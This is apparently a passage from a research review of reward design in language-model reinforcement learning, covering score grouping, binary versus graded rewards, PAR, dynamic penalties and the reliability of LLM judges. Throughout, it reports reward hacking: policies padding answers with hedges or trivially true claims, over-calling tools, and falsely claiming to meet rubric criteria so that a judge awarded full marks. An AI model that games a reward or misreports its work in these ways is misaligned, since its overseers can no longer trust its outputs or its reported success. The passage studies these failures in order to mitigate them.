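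### Grouping scores into levels

Their remedy needs no new labels and no retraining of the reward model. During training, it sorts the responses to each prompt into groups:

1. Score each response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units, a technique called dropout. The spread of the four scores estimates how uncertain the score is.
2. For each pair of responses, calculate the probability that their scores really differ by less than a set amount.
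3. Put responses in the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group.
4. Replace the scores with consecutive whole numbers, in order of the groups' average scores.

For Skywork V1, the set amount was 10 points and the required probability was 80%. The researchers chose these values using 13 handwritten prompts. Grouping increased training time by about 15%.

Suppose the repeated scores for each Wimbledon answer have a standard deviation of 2 points. Djokovic could share a group with the two winners of the women's doubles, who scored −1.7 and −8.2, because the true gap between the highest and lowest of the three has an 86% chance of being below 10 points. Farah and his doubles partner, at −19.3 and −15.4, would land in a lower group with both wrong answers. Grouping would remove the false differences among the top three, but it would not correct scores that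 are wrong.

The researchers tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 where each prompt has several equally good answers. They also tried a simpler method that splits the scores into two levels at the median. Each cell gives discriminative ability first and specificity second.

| Reward model | Original scores | Grouped | Cut at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% / 42.4% | 97.4% / 52.5% | 67.6% / 60.4% |
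| Skywork V2 | 98.1% / 45.2% | 96.0% / 50.4% | 67.3% / 60.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% / 41.4% | 82.6% / 78.5% | 66.5% / 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% / 35.4% | 85.4% / 56.0% | 65.7% / 58.7% |

Splitting the scores at the median lost so much discriminative ability that the average of the two measures fell below that of the original scores for all four models. A median split puts about half the responses on each level whatever their quality, so if six of eight answers are right, two of the right ones end up on the lower level with the wrong ones. These results suggest that a few levels that depend on the scores work better than a forced split into two. They don't rule out a two-level reward with a well-placed cut-off, which the theory recommends when answers are simply right or wrong.

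Grouping also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2's own measure, from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. That measure requires every good answer to outscore every bad one, so a single tie between a good answer and a bad one counts as a failure. Whether the extra ties do more good than harm depends on what a language model learns from the grouped scores.

### Training on grouped scores

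In the clearest test, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately introduced a flaw into the labels. They built preference pairs from prompts with instructions that a program can check. In 80% or 90% of the pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the rest, both responses were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They fitted ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models to these pairs, then trained Llama-3.1-8B against those reward models.

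With 20% hedging pairs and continuous scores, the model got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as it used more and more hedging words. It was soon adding "possibly" to almost every clause of its answer to a riddle. With 10%, hedging still did some harm, but without an obvious collapse. When the researchers grouped the scores, the model hedged only a little more and kept following instructions. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

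This is strong evidence that finely graded rewards can cause over-optimisation, because the grouped and ungrouped runs used the same reward models, a program measured quality throughout training, and each curve averages three runs.

A second experiment used the four existing reward models. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 60,000 prompts without checking any answers, then tested it on instruction-following and two sets of mathematics problems. With two strengths of KL penalty, this gave 24 comparisons. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and significantly worse in none. These are the results on MATH, the harder mathematics test, where the model scored 47.2% before training:

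| Reward model | β = 0.01, original | β = 0.01, grouped | β = 0.05, original | β = 0.05, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Grouping was never significantly worse, but that result is weaker than it sounds. With Skywork V2 and β = 0.05, the average was 18 points lower with grouping because one of the three runs failed. The failure also produced a standard deviation of 28 points, so the drop was not statistically significant. Some runs with the original scores failed in the same way, so grouping may not have caused the failure. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β sometimes helped more than grouping. For GRM, raising β gained 9.0 points with the original scores, while grouping at the lower β gained 6.4. For ArmoRM,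 raising β barely helped, while grouping helped a great deal.

### An all-or-nothing reward for factual accuracy

The coarsest reward has only two values. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used such a reward to train language models to state fewer falsehoods. For each response, their system retrieves relevant web pages and uses another language model to check whether they contradict the response. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

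They compared this binary reward with VeriScore, a continuous reward that splits a response into separate claims and measures the share that the retrieved pages support. A response with eight true claims and two false ones gets a VeriScore of 0.8 and a binary reward of 0. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the VeriScore to 0.9, but the binary reward stays at 0 until the model removes both errors.

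The table shows the results for two Qwen3 models. The error rates are the shares of false claims in long answers and of wrong answers to short questions. The AlpacaEval score represents overall quality.

| Model and reward | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| 8B, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| 8B, binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
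| 4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| 4B, VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
| 4B, binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

VeriScore made both models more accurate but lowered the quality of their answers, especially for the larger model. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that models trained on VeriScore wrote vague statements that were trivially true, or added correct facts nobody had asked for. Models trained on the binary reward did neither. In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

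Part of the improvement on short questions comes from the model declining to answer. The binary reward gives full marks for "I don't know", and on one set of questions the 8-billion-parameter model learned to abstain 55% of the time. It mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it did attempt rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

Further tests separate the effects of how many levels a reward has and what it measures. When the same language model rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of passing or failing the response, training exploited the rater's bias toward certain styles. This supports the case against fine gradations. But turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a cutoff of 0.5 still lowered answer quality, because a response could pass by diluting its errors with easy true claims. Having only two levels therefore isn't enough to prevent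 gaming. When the KL penalty was too weak, training also exploited the original binary reward, producing answers too short and uninformative to contain a mistake.

### Partial credit for the wrong thing

Partial credit can also lead training away from the task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching for information. Its reward combined points for correct answers with separate points for good habits, such as grounding answers in the retrieved text and keeping to the required format. Between about step 500 and step 1,000, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the reward held at about 0.50, because the model kept earning points for good habits as it got fewer answers right. Training later collapsed, and allowing longer responses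 did not prevent a second collapse.

The cure kept the reward continuous. Verma measured correctness by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of the answer match the words of the correct one, and changed the reward to

$$F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A$$

where *A* stands for the points for good habits. Suppose *A* can be at most 1. In a plain sum, a wrong answer with perfect habits gets 1 point, more than a half-right answer with none. In the new formula, the wrong answer gets 0, and a half-right answer with perfect habits gets about 0.81. According to Verma, this stopped the reward hacking. The evidence comes from one small agent, but it suggests that the fault lay in paying for habits separately, since partial credit for correctness remained.

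*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) and *ZeroSearch* (2025) suggest that a reward is easier to game when it doesn't penalize excess, whether or not it is graded. In *One Policy Is Enough*, a model learned to call chemistry software. When it was rewarded for the share of necessary calls it made, it called nearly everything, about 18 calls per question. Also penalizing unnecessary calls reduced this to about 3. Both rewards were graded. In *ZeroSearch*, a model trained with a coarser reward for exact matches wrote very long answers to improve its chances of including the right one. The researchers switched to a graded F1 reward, under which a correct two-word answer scores 1 and a 20-word answer that contains it scores 0.18.

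### What these results imply for labels

Neither the factuality experiments nor Verma's search agent used preference labels to compute the reward, so they can't show whether graded labels are better or worse than win/loss labels. They do show that a reward with many levels gives a model more ways to raise its reward slightly without doing the task.

Viswanathan and colleagues used preference-trained reward models, but most had learned from win/loss labels. These labels contributed to the problem in the hedging experiment, because a hedged response that beat an equally correct one got the same label as a correct response that beat a failed one. A judge giving scores could have recorded the gap between the two equally correct responses as close to zero. The experiment therefore shows a continuous reward going wrong after training on labels that left out the strength of preference, a problem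 graded labels are meant to reduce.

Graded labels can also train a reward model to score two responses equally, because a soft target of 50% moves their scores closer together. This may be why including ties in the training data made reward models more accurate in experiments by Liu, Pan and colleagues.

There is some evidence against expecting too much from continuous scores. ArmoRM, unlike the other three existing models, learned largely from absolute ratings, and it had the lowest specificity of the four. This evidence is weak because ArmoRM also differs from the others in many other ways. An LLM judge that gives 0.82 and 0.79 to equally good answers would also add a false difference to the training data, though a much smaller one than a win/loss label implies.

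A developer could use graded labels and a coarse reward together. Viswanathan and colleagues describe the ordered-level method of Afsharrad and colleagues as the work closest to their own. That method uses graded labels to learn where one level of preference ends and the next begins, while grouping finds levels in the scores of a finished reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues did not vary the labels, so it remains unknown whether better labels would make grouping less useful.

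### When every attempt scores the same

Coarse rewards also have a serious disadvantage. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so it learns nothing from a prompt when every response gets the same reward. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem, each graded pass or fail with a 10% chance of passing, all eight fail 43% of the time. At a 1% chance of passing, all eight fail 92% of the time, so a binary reward usually gives no signal on the problems the model most needs to learn. Easy problems can also give no signal. At a 90% chance of passing, all eight attempts pass 43% of the time.

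Verma recommends continuous rewards for this reason, provided the score measures the goal rather than something that usually accompanies it. In one of Verma's runs, training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the loss was zero on 70% of the steps. The model still learned from the other steps, so missing signals can slow training without stopping it.

Graded rewards can also stop distinguishing between responses. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored responses against a list of criteria. As training went on, the model more often claimed to have met the criteria even when it had left out the explanation the prompt asked for, and the judge often accepted these claims. By step 600, the judge gave all eight responses full marks for 41.2% of prompts, even though the scale allowed finer distinctions.

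When the scores for a prompt's responses vary, a median cut always ranks some responses above others. The grouping method can instead put them all on one level and skip the prompt. This is right if the responses are equally good, but it discards useful information if the reward model had detected a real difference. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping may slow learning and limit how good a model gets.

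### Limiting the score

A reward can stay continuous and still have a ceiling. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the reward model's score for a new response with its score for a reference response to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

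The reward is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response would beat the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. Raising its lead from 0 to 2 points adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 6 points adds only 0.015. Training therefore strongly rewards initial improvements but adds almost no reward for pushing scores to extremes, where the reward model is least reliable. IPO applies the same idea to training without a reward model.

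Fu and colleagues tested PAR on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning, which has a win rate of 50% by definition. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 at each method's best point and after one full pass through the data.

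| Treatment of the score | Best point | After one pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running average | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% |

PAR prevented the collapse but did not improve the best model. Without it, a developer would have to stop training at the right moment, which is hard when the reward is still rising. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running average of the scores, so the ceiling rises as scores rise. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the rescaling method also got worse, but PAR did not. They still expect reward hacking to appear if training goes on long enough.

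Some of this benefit may be specific to PPO. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, and a win rate of 0.1% looks like a breakdown in training as well as reward hacking. When the researchers used GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking, and PAR helped only slightly. GRPO can also partly undo PAR's compression of rewards. If every response in a group scores 4 to 6 points above the reference, PAR compresses their rewards into a narrow range, but GRPO then divides by the group's spread, which stretches them out again. GRPO doesn't always prevent reward hacking, since it also occurred in the hedging experiment, where Viswanathan and colleagues used GRPO.

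A ceiling also doesn't separate deserved high scores from undeserved ones. PAR never changes the order in which the reward model ranks two responses, so a response that scores higher only because it hedges still gets a higher reward. PAR does limit how much extra reward such an error can add during training.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues keep the continuous score and subtract points for specific tricks as they appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for suspicious habits among the ones that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and the reward becomes

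$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

A habit is no longer penalized once it disappears from the sampled responses. The table compares this method, which the researchers call Dynalize, with training on the same reward model alone.

| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
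| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties led to better responses with lower reward-model scores, as we would expect if they removed tricks that the reward model overvalued. Unlike PAR, they also raised the best score. Quality still fell slightly after its peak on both tasks, so the method reduces over-optimisation without eliminating it. It also acts only after a habit has begun to spread. Replies that began with "Okay" became more common, as they had without penalties, until the method began penalising them.

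Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which a response without the tricks found in counselling beat one with them, and added these to the original 30,000. When they trained against the new reward model, quality again rose and then fell, but the language model exploited mostly different tricks. The new pairs had win/loss labels, so this did not test graded labels, though those too can cover only tricks that appear in the data.

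### One number for several qualities

The broadest objection applies to any single score, however many levels it has. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that quality has many aspects, such as accuracy, safety and style, and that a single number hides the trade-offs between them. Training then improves whichever aspect affects the number most and neglects the rest. Three of these researchers also developed CU-DPO (Mohsin and colleagues), which uses a single score of this kind to choose training pairs.

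Their method, GPRL, starts from a preference model that compares two responses on three learned dimensions. On each dimension, a response is a point in a plane, and which response wins depends on the angle between the points. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle would each beat one neighbour and lose to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors. No single score can represent such a cycle. Training then works as follows:

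1. The language model writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. On each dimension, the method averages how well each response does against the other seven.
3. It rescales these averages so that every dimension has the same spread within the group.
4. It adds the rescaled values, with weights that depend on the prompt, and trains on the total.

If the three weights are equal, a response that is one standard deviation above average in length but one below in both accuracy and safety has a total of −1, so training makes it less probable. Without the rescaling, a large enough difference in length could outweigh the other two. The method also tracks how much each dimension contributes to the variation between responses. If one dimension starts to dominate, the method reduces its weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

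The researchers compared GPRL with ordinary GRPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on the same preference pairs. After three passes, GPRL won 56.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model won 41.9%. GRPO had peaked earlier and then declined. GPRL also produced shorter responses on average and did better on three other benchmarks.

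Most of the gain comes from using three dimensions instead of one. With one, GPRL scored 44.2%. But several dimensions alone did not prevent over-optimisation. Without the automatic adjustment of weights and KL penalty, GPRL's win rate also fell during longer training, and by the fifth pass it was 8.7 points lower than with the adjustment.

The theory is weaker than the experiments. Umer and colleagues claim to prove that GPRL rejects a response that exploits one dimension, while any single score would reward it. They assume that the weighted losses on the other dimensions exceed the gain on the exploited one, which means that the total is lower. They also assume that the exploit raises the single score. But a single score that added up the dimensions with the same weights would fall too, and GPRL reduces each response to one total before training on it.

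Giving every dimension the same spread can also be a mistake. When Verma tried a similar rescaling for the search agent, it weakened the incentive to answer correctly, because correctness then counted no more than minor habits. The results may differ because a factual question has one aspect that should outweigh the others, while an open-ended request often does not. GPRL also depends on its preference model to find the right dimensions, since rescaling can't add accuracy if none of them represents it.

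## Can graded scores be measured reliably?

A score gap can improve training only if the judge measured it accurately. People and language models both make errors when they score responses. Random errors mostly cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent bias toward long or confident answers does not.

### Why comparisons became standard

Raters differ in how strict they are and in how much of the scale they use. Suppose one rater gives two responses 4 and 3, a stricter rater gives them 3 and 2, and a third gives them 5 and 1. The first two raters record the same gap, while the third records a gap four times as large. Subtracting one response's score from the other's therefore removes differences in strictness but not differences in how much of the scale raters use. Rescaling each rater's scores by their spread, as Whitfill and Slocum did with payment values, deals with those remaining differences.

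A comparison avoids both problems because the rater only has to pick the better of two responses. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' agreement, measured by Kendall's *W* (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings from 1 to 5. Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

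Ratings still helped set the scale. Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.28 points on average. Using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as reference points reduced the difference to 0.16.

Raters' standards also drift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can also vote that both are bad. The study kept only votes on models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, "both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes, and its share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share also rose among votes by the same visitor. However, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

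The data contain no prompt text, so the researchers' controls may have missed a shift toward harder questions. If visitors' standards did rise, a rating of 4 from 2023 means something different from a 4 in 2024. A change in strictness would not remove the gap between two ratings made on the same day, but a reward model fitted to the ratings themselves would learn from inconsistent labels. Chen and colleagues found that other unchanged models can serve as a reference. Subtracting the monthly change in votes on those models reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

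### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues tested whether label format affects the reward models trained on those labels. Annotators' agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was moderate at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

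The researchers then kept the three most similar annotations for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22% of pairs, where the annotations averaged to no preference, raised it to 0.878. After a similar selection of annotations, the helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.791.

These figures don't show that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, because discarding disagreements raises agreement in any format. The last step also removed many of the close pairs, where graded and win/loss labels differ most.

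The comparison of formats used reward models trained from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested on RewardBench, whose four categories include Chat-Hard and Reasoning.

| Training method | Labels | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | Winners only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with an offset | Winners and strength | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
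| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | Winners and strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | Ratings, winners and strength | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training makes full use of preference strength. Their results partly support this. Ratings and weighted preferences did about equally well, and combining them did best, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But the offset also used preference strength and gained nothing overall, so the choice of loss function also matters.

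Strength mattered even less when they trained language models directly on the preferences. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 40.4% for ordinary DPO, 41.1% with an offset and 41.0% with weighting. The standard errors were about 1.7 points. These results are for finished models, so they don't show whether any version was less prone to over-optimisation.

### How well raters agree

In recent studies, agreement between ratings ranges from good to almost none, depending on what people are asked to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When the same person rated a pair again after a long delay, the rating changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different people's ratings were within one point in 78% to 84% of cases. One point is a small error for a single rating,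 but as large as many of the score gaps that graded labels are supposed to record.

Agreement was much lower in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where 16 experts rated a language model's responses from 1 to 5. The average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.158, while an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging removes much of the individual noise. If the experts' errors were independent, one expert's ratings would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, which is still far below the judge's 0.715.

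Comparisons don't guarantee agreement either. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three people chose between responses to the same conversations. On average, pairs of them made the same choice 57.6% of the time, and kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences in taste, which changing the format would not remove.

### How noisy are LLM judges?

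An LLM judge can give different scores to the same response because it samples its output at random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score each response 10 times. The most consistent judges gave their most common score for a response only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

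The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge agreed with GPT-4 about which response was better in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two in 42.5%, and favoured the other response in 7.4%. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%, while agreement with GPT-4 rose to 61.2% and disagreement to 11.7%.

Developers can get a steadier score than a sampled rating by using the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible rating. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the weighted average is 7.4 every time. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores based on the judges' internal probabilities matched or beat sampled ratings in average accuracy, by up to 5 percentage points.

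LLM comparisons are noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict. The responses were deliberately close in quality, with average scores only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that produce most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking models, because the responses are so close.

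This kind of inconsistency can be useful for training. If a judge picks A in 27 of 50 trials, 54% is a sensible soft target for a close pair, whereas a single trial would give a win/loss label that is wrong almost half the time.

Asking the judge how confident it is may not give the same information. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared the relevance of search results and reversed their choice in about 24% to 45% of pairs when the order changed. In around three quarters of these reversals, the judge was more than 95% confident both times. For those pairs, a soft target taken from a single order would be almost a hard target, and which response it favored would depend on the order.

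### Do distracting features change the verdict?

Random noise doesn't favour any particular kind of response, but a judge's tastes do. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features affect comparisons more than absolute scores. They used four open-weight judges, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. Their main experiment used conversations from MT-Bench:

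1. A judge compared two responses, and also scored each one separately from 1 to 7.
2. Another model rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change or correct its facts.
3. The judge evaluated the pair again, and the researchers counted how often the rewritten response now won.

The rewritten response won about 35% of comparisons, but when the judge scored the responses separately, it overtook the other response in only about 9% of cases. The results were similar for all three features, and the large judges were not consistently more robust than the small ones.

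Some reversals may be justified, because a more polite or confident answer to an open-ended question can be better. A second experiment avoided this ambiguity by telling judges to consider only whether responses followed formatting instructions, which a program could check. When both responses followed every instruction, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and comparisons in only 2% to 7%. When one response broke an instruction but sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, but the accuracy of separate scores stayed about the same.

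These results support scoring responses separately for tasks with clear criteria. They are less conclusive about training on score gaps, because the researchers counted how often the winner changed, not how much the scores changed. If assertiveness raises a response's score from 4.0 to 4.3 and the competing response scores 5, the winner stays the same. A language model trained on those scores could still learn that assertiveness raises its score, as happens with oversensitive reward models.

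Separate scoring has its own biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a judge chooses a score from a list of descriptions, the order of the descriptions affects its choice. The effect appeared across six judges and four datasets.

### When a tie hides a real difference

Ties are correct when two responses are equally good, but they lose information when one is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same responses directly, only 3.9% of pairs tied.

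Landesberg used the dataset's quality labels to measure how much of the possible improvement over a random choice each method achieved. Separate scores achieved 21.1% and comparisons 61.2%. When the scores tied but the labels differed, GPT-5 picked the better response 78.5% of the time by comparing the two. The advantage of comparisons did not always hold when GPT-5 had to choose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

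The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Tripathi and colleagues built pairs with irrelevant differences, while many of Landesberg's pairs had real differences that GPT-5 could detect only when it saw the responses side by side. A judge who sees both responses and states how much better one is might combine the advantages of scoring and comparison, but neither study tested that format.

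Comparisons may do better than ratings partly because of how judges use the rating scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons matched human scores of papers better than ratings did, but that the advantage disappeared after recalibration. The judges had put the papers in a reasonable order but placed the scores badly. Badly placed scores distort the gaps between papers even when the order is right.

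### What a noisy score does to training

Mohsin and colleagues measured the noise in the judge that scored solutions for CU-DPO. They had it score 200 solutions five times each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a standard deviation of 0.087.

Suppose solution A is truly better than solution B by 0.10, and the errors in the two scores are independent and normally distributed. The error in the score gap then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.087, or 0.123. The probability that B gets the higher score is

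$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.10}{0.123}\right) \approx 21\%$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The probability is 34% for a true gap of 0.05 and less than 1% for a gap of 0.30. In CU-DPO's second stage, a quarter of the pairs had recorded gaps below 0.15, where reversals are common.

Now suppose the judge reverses the gap of 0.10. With a win/loss label, the target probability for A drops from 1 to 0. With a soft target, if one point of score equals one Bradley-Terry point, the target moves from 0.525 to 0.475. At the start of training, the push in the wrong direction is 0.5 with the win/loss label and 0.025 with the soft target.

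The correct push is just as weak with the soft target, so the graded label doesn't make this pair more informative. The benefit comes from combining many pairs. Graded labels give more influence to large gaps, which the judge rarely reverses. They also average out to about the right value. If training can't distinguish between many similar pairs with a true gap of 0.10, it learns from their average label. The win/loss labels favour the better solution 79% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.3, while the soft targets average about 52.5%, which implies the true gap of 0.10.

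CU-DPO lacks this protection because its loss uses only which solution scored higher. The protection also depends on the scale of the score gaps. If developers multiplied every gap by 10 before converting it to a probability, a reversal would move the target from 73% to 27%.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Scoring each response several times and averaging the results reduces random error, but it can make the effect of a bias worse. Suppose the judge adds 0.15 to any response with a confident tone, and a plain response is truly better than a confident one by 0.10. On average, the judge then scores the confident one 0.05 higher. The table shows how often the judge gives the worse response the higher score.

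| Scores averaged for each response | Without bias | With a bias of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 66% |
| 5 | 3% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 97% |

If the judge is biased towards confident responses, more careful measurement makes it more consistently wrong. Soft targets don't correct the bias, because their average would also favour the confident response.

Training can exploit bias more easily than noise because bias is predictable. A language model can't learn to write responses that get high scores by chance, but if the judge favors confidence, it can learn to sound confident in every response. If two responses differ only in tone, a score gap of 0.15 with β = 0.1 sets a training target that multiplies the confident response's likelihood relative to the plain one by about 4.5. A win/loss label would set no limit on this increase. Graded labels can therefore restrain a small bias, but they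 don't identify the preference for confidence as a mistake.

A judge can also pick the right winner for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the explanations that LLM judges gave for their choices with explanations written by people. The judge's explanation was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In one example, the judge praised a response's structure and missed the factual errors in its rival. A judge that agrees with human labels may therefore still choose badly once a language model has learned to produce well-structured responses with inaccurate facts.

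### Agreement between judges

Mohsin and colleagues compared their LLM judge's rankings with those of four other LLM judges and found an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.797. They infer from this agreement that their scores are free of biases specific to one judge. The agreement is reasonable evidence for that, but all five judges could share a bias, especially if their training data were similar.

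Shared bias can increase agreement between judges. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and each judge adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Two judges' scores then correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.89 with true quality. If all the judges also favor some unrelated feature, which adds a shared variance of 0.5 to their scores, the correlation between judges rises to 0.86 while their correlation with true quality falls to 0.76.

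Real judges show a similar pattern. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, correlations were 0.79 to 0.86 between LLM judges, 0.69 to 0.72 between people, and about 0.59 to 0.70 between judges and people. If judges and people measured the same quality with independent errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would be about 0.76. The lower figures suggest that the judges share something that people don't, which could be a skill or a bias. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models agreed with each other more than people did on nine of ten questions about online comments.

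Checking scores against correct answers is more informative. Mohsin and colleagues also did this, and their judge's scores correlated at 0.87 with correctness on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Open-ended requests rarely allow such a check, and collecting more comparisons from the same judge doesn't replace it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't separate the quality of responses from a judge's preferences about presentation. If longer responses keep winning, they may be better, or the judge may just favor length. Across 15 judges, the preference for longer responses was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so developers need to test the judge they plan to use.
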